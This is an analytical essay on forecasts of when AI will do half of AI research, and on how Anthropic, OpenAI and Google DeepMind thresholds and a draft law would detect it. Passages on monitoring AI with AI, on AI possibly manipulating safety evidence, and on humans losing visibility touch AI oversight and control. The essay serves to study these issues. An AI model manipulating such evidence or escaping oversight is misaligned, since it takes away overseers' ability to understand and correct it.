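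The same arithmetic can estimate when AI will reach the crossover by supplying half of progress. On METR's figures, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace without AI's added help. If AI causes all further acceleration, it will supply half of the progress once the pace reaches twice that, or 2.36 times the old pace. If the pace is 1.9 in October 2026, it would reach 2.36 about two months later in the faster version and three and a half months later in the slower one. If the pace stays at 1.9, AI's share will remain below half.

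### The AI Futures Project's update

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the gain from AI, defined as the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. With Daniel Kokotajlo's median values, the uplift starts at 2, the gain doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

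An uplift of 2 already means AI does half of the coding labour. On these numbers, coding met the labour rule for the crossover 21 months before the event in the forecast.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They take the report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

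This is the closest to a crossover of the events forecasters have dated. It resembles parity, the point where AI's Shapley share passes one half, but is somewhat stricter because the AI has to beat the world's best researchers, not just the company's own.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
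| Extend the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use the same company's data. The simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier, and any new bottleneck, which would make them later.

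The full model does include feedback. Since August it has also required a new training run before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast growth less likely. The filter is a problem because it keeps only a small set of unusual runs. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. If the real cause was partly something else, such as extra chips for experiments, those runs match the speed-up but misrepresent its cause, and February 2027 is too early. The date also moved later when the group required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

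In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the uplift figures, arguing that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91 percent of its experiment compute, or 98 percent of its researchers, rather than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3.

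This is a good way to ask the question, because it makes people state how much they would trade. But OpenAI's researchers compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift is about 2, and AI does about half of the labour at OpenAI. The labour measure may therefore have only just reached one half there, or may not have reached it yet.

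Others take METR's report seriously but are more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Davidson thinks full automation is closer than it seemed, but says the evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way".

### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

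In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for this is 2040.

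None of these gives a date for the crossover. Erdil could accept that AI does 90% of the research labour at Anthropic and still keep the 2040 estimate, because a high share does not make growth accelerate if research gets harder quickly enough.

Their main disagreement is about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself by many factors of ten while the company's chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give the scenario more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. If it doesn't happen, progress has to wait for more chips and data, which makes a much later date reasonable.

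Kokotajlo expects many of today's limits to disappear once AI does the research. For example, current models need far more data than people do to learn a skill. He treats this as a research problem that automated researchers would solve fairly quickly, after which AI could learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. If that is right, a shortage of data outside AI research would not hold AI back for long.

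METR's report can't settle this, as Tadepalli points out. It concerns progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Kokotajlo's position depends on both steps going quickly, which is a reason to have less confidence in his date for superintelligence than in his date for automated research.

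The two forecasts are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Raising the probability that Kokotajlo is right from 20 percent to 50 percent takes evidence that is four times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, and one good year of data could provide it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who followed the subject closely mostly underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figures imply 1.6 or 1.7. In the spring, Todd put the effect at about 1.2 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it too early to say whether an acceleration had begun.

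*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. By August, his median was November 2027, and the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. In November, the group put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. These revisions are a reason to take short forecasts seriously, but the dates are not precise estimates, since a single report can move them so far.

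Greenblatt's record is more useful than the miss suggests, because he said in advance what would change his mind. In April, his median forecast, published by Redwood Research, was that AI would reach parity with people in AI research in five years. He said he would cut this to about 2.5 years if he came to believe that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, which in his formula makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. METR's figures are close to that. Counting 2.5 years from October 2026 gives parity in spring 2029, well after the AI Futures Project's date. This date applies Greenblatt's April rule and is not his current forecast.

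### What to look for in 2027

Anthropic's pace of progress, measured alongside its experiment compute and staff, would be the most informative thing to watch. In the slower compounding version above, the pace reaches four times the old one around July 2027, when Anthropic's models would be gaining about 15 points a quarter on its capabilities index, compared with about 7 now. If that happened without faster growth in chips or hiring, it would strongly favour Kokotajlo's view. If Claude came to lead most of the research while the pace stayed near twice the old one, that would favour Erdil's, because it would mean that something other than labour was limiting progress. A faster pace with a surge in experiment compute would fit either view.

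Anthropic's automation index could help sooner. The straight line gives 43 percent for December 2026, and the S-curve that rises to 100 percent gives 79 percent. A figure still near 30 percent then would suggest the rise was levelling off.

The most direct evidence on the crossover, as judged by the Shapley rule, would come from AI working alone. A company could let agents take a research project from the first idea to a tested method, and compare the result with that of a human team without AI. If the agents regularly did better on open-ended projects, the Superhuman AI Researcher would be close. If they still got stuck at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's main forecast would have failed, though Kokotajlo allows that full automation may take until 2028 or 2029.

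Erdil's own predictions for 2027 are less helpful for deciding between Erdil's view and Kokotajlo's. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game in the Steam online store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects more than that, so both views would fit if these predictions came true.

A deliberate slowdown would invalidate most of these tests. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes there won't be one, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to limit the pace of development.

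## Applying the thresholds that companies and governments have set

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. No company's rule uses the word "crossover", but a laboratory that meets this threshold is close to the crossover by one measure and probably well past it by others.

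### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Under the July 2026 version, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

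A dramatic acceleration has to meet several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
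- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only tripled, researchers would have to make training methods 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

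If AI causes the whole doubling, the laboratory is at the crossover under the progress-multiplier rule, because it would progress half as fast without AI. The crossover comes earlier under other rules. The table extends Anthropic's example, assuming that AI causes all the speed-up, that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that compute grows at its usual rate. It ignores the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

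| Overall pace compared with normal | AI's share of overall progress | AI's share of research progress | AI's share of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 times | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 5 times | 80% | 89% | 99% |

If AI's contribution rose gradually, a laboratory could therefore pass the crossover in research labour at 1.2 times the normal pace, and the crossover in research progress at 1.5 times, without meeting this part of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. A threshold of 1.5 times the normal pace would be reasonable, though METR's range of estimates for Anthropic shows that 1.5 would be hard to tell from 2.

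### When only part of the speed-up comes from AI

AI need not cause the whole doubling. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase and hiring caused the rest, AI would supply 40 percent of current progress. If AI caused half of the increase, it would supply 25 percent. Either share of the increase could count as "substantial", so a laboratory could double its old pace before it reached the crossover.

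The threshold may require a laboratory to double the pace expected without AI, rather than its old pace. Suppose a laboratory moves at twice its old pace and half of the increase comes from hiring. Without AI, it would still move at 1.5 times its old pace. To double that, it would have to reach three times its old pace, and AI would then supply half of its progress. On this reading, the threshold is the same as the progress-multiplier rule and can't be met before the crossover.

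The policy does not specify whether the pace expected without AI should account for the laboratory's extra staff and chips. If it should, the separate condition about the cause of the doubling adds almost nothing. But Anthropic may have meant the pace it would expect if staff and chips had grown as usual, in which case the condition is needed to exclude a doubling caused by the extra staff and chips.

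The threshold can also come much later than the crossover. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that a laboratory would progress at only a third of its old pace without AI, but with AI it kept exactly the old pace. AI would supply two thirds of the progress, and the laboratory would still not meet the threshold by this route. Anthropic changed the policy in July to make this clear, reasoning that if progress was steady or slowing, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue and not accelerate. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

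This makes sense if the aim is to detect an intelligence explosion, since a laboratory can pass the crossover without its growth speeding up. But it leaves out another reason to care how much of the work AI does. People in the laboratory with steady progress could gradually lose their understanding of how its models are built, and the pace of progress would not reveal it. In the November filing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility" into some processes as it uses Claude to accelerate its work.

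The other route, replacing all the research staff, would miss a gradual rise almost entirely. A laboratory where AI did 95 percent of every project but people had to do the rest would not qualify, even if its output had risen 20-fold. The route through faster progress matters for this reason. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November, did not seem close to replacing the staff.

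### How the threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. The two ways of meeting the current threshold resemble these levels, except that the first now requires replacing all researchers rather than only entry-level ones.

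Anthropic changed what it would do when a model reached a threshold more than it changed how it measured the threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the earlier policy, the company would stop training such a model unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

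Anthropic has also revised the wording twice since then. In April, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller definition after readers pointed out that the language about doubling progress could be clearer. In July, it revised the wording again and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Redefining a threshold while approaching it invites suspicion, and the July change does make the threshold harder to meet. But the clarification has a sound reason, and it did not stop Anthropic from concluding four months later that it had met the threshold.

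### Whether Anthropic has met it

The dispute began with Anthropic's risk report, published in August, which covered its models up to 15 July. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at below a factor of 2 in the public version, but was less certain in the private version. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

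Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but it considered AI a key factor in keeping progress fast afterwards. This help should count as AI causing the acceleration, because the policy compares current progress with what would happen without AI. Suppose a new training method doubled the pace in 2025, its benefits then ran out, and AI's help replaced them. AI did not start the acceleration, but the pace would have fallen back without AI's help.

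In its review of the report, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. These judgments are compatible, because a plausible claim can still be probably false.

Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, as successive versions of its share prospectus show:

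| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the 2 November version, Anthropic also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It removed that line on 10 November. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both assessments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

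Between the two November amendments, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading if the right comparison is with Anthropic's earlier pace, because its pace had roughly doubled.

The conclusion is less secure if the comparison is with today's laboratory without AI. By METR's figures, AI had made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. To meet the threshold on this reading, progress would have to speed up from 1.9 to about 2.36 times the old pace.

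The choice of baseline matters too. METR used a relatively slow period for Anthropic as its baseline, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. For example, if Anthropic had once sustained 1.2 times METR's baseline without much help from AI, its current pace would be only about 1.6 times that earlier pace.

However, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, which makes its November conclusion easier to defend. If the acceleration compounds as in the simple projections above, the pace reaches 2.36 between December 2026 and late January 2027. A company that believed one of these projections in November could conclude that it had met the threshold even on the stricter reading.

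Allowing for expectations is useful because, by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the laboratory has already done the research behind it and may be using the resulting models to build the next ones. But outsiders have to trust a forecast, since Anthropic redacted the ones METR saw. The filing also doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The policy sets no time limit on an expectation, so in principle a company that foresaw a doubling in five years could declare the threshold met today.

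The determination is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to make progress much faster, but weaker evidence that AI already supplies half of the progress. Anthropic had a commercial reason to announce it, since faster research may appeal to investors, but the announcement also brings safety obligations and scrutiny. Companies are also legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which makes a careless claim less likely.

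### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Its plans for this stage include ambitious research on security, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies, and better internal attempts to break the safeguards on its products. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

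These records would help measure the crossover as well as help with safety. A complete log of what people and agents did would give a better estimate of AI's share of the labour than lines of code or agent hours. The difficulty is that AI would do much of the monitoring of AI.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry address this problem and are much more demanding. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. The developer should also consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence, because AI may by then do much of the research behind such arguments. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not.

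Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. Either situation would be hard to establish when several companies have similar capabilities and keep most of their evidence private. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

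In its November determination, Anthropic declared the threshold met without identifying a model that meets it, but some of the policy's obligations depend on individual models. The policy defines a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold, and requires a full outside review when a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions. On a literal reading, the review requirement does not yet apply, although the commitments about delay also cover imminent models. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

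Its next risk report should show how it resolves this. The policy calls for one every three to six months, so the report is due by mid-February 2027. An outside review of the forecasts would be especially useful, even if the forecasts stayed private.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic told investors it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build future frontier models by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. Such changes would restrict full recursive self-improvement but not the crossover, since people could keep control of the important decisions while AI did most of the work.

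### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy in 2025 that sets two levels for AI that improves AI. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic changed its own four times between April and July 2026), so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets the lower level, called High, at AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If the assistant does as much work as the researcher, labour doubles and AI supplies half of it. High is therefore close to the crossover in research labour, and a laboratory could reach it with overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. At this level, OpenAI requires stronger security to prevent theft of the model.

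OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is full automation of AI research. The sign of it would be either an AI that is a superhuman research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI caused the whole speed-up, it would account for 80 percent of overall progress. At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This response is much stronger than Anthropic's, but it would come at a much later stage. If AI's contribution rose gradually, a laboratory could go from a small speed-up to four times its old pace while remaining at OpenAI's lower level, High.

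Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets two levels, the lower of which covers AI that people have used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The upper level covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at the upper level. It also extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, which matters because a model can speed up research long before the public can use it.

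The lower level is the closest of these to Anthropic's dramatic acceleration, but it would probably be reached later than a threshold that allows for forecasts, because it depends on progress that has already happened. "Historical rates" also needs a fixed starting date. A laboratory that sped up by 30 percent a year might never look substantially faster than it was the year before, yet after three years it would be moving 2.2 times as fast.

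### Limiting the pace by law

The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would instead let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A regulator would not necessarily have to determine what caused the growth. It could avoid the argument over whether AI was responsible for 80 percent or 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, and it could act against a dangerous pace even if most of the growth came from extra chips.

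A limit would still require an agreed way to measure capability. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tests. If the law allowed no more than twice the old pace, the same laboratory could be well within the limit or 45 percent over it. The regulator would have to choose the scale in advance, and companies would then have a reason to make progress that the scale did not measure.

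A limit on pace would also miss a gradual transfer of work from people to AI if models kept improving at a steady rate. A company might comply with the limit by employing fewer researchers while its AI did more, which would bring it closer to the crossover. To detect this, the government would need to know how much of the work AI does as well as how quickly the models improve.
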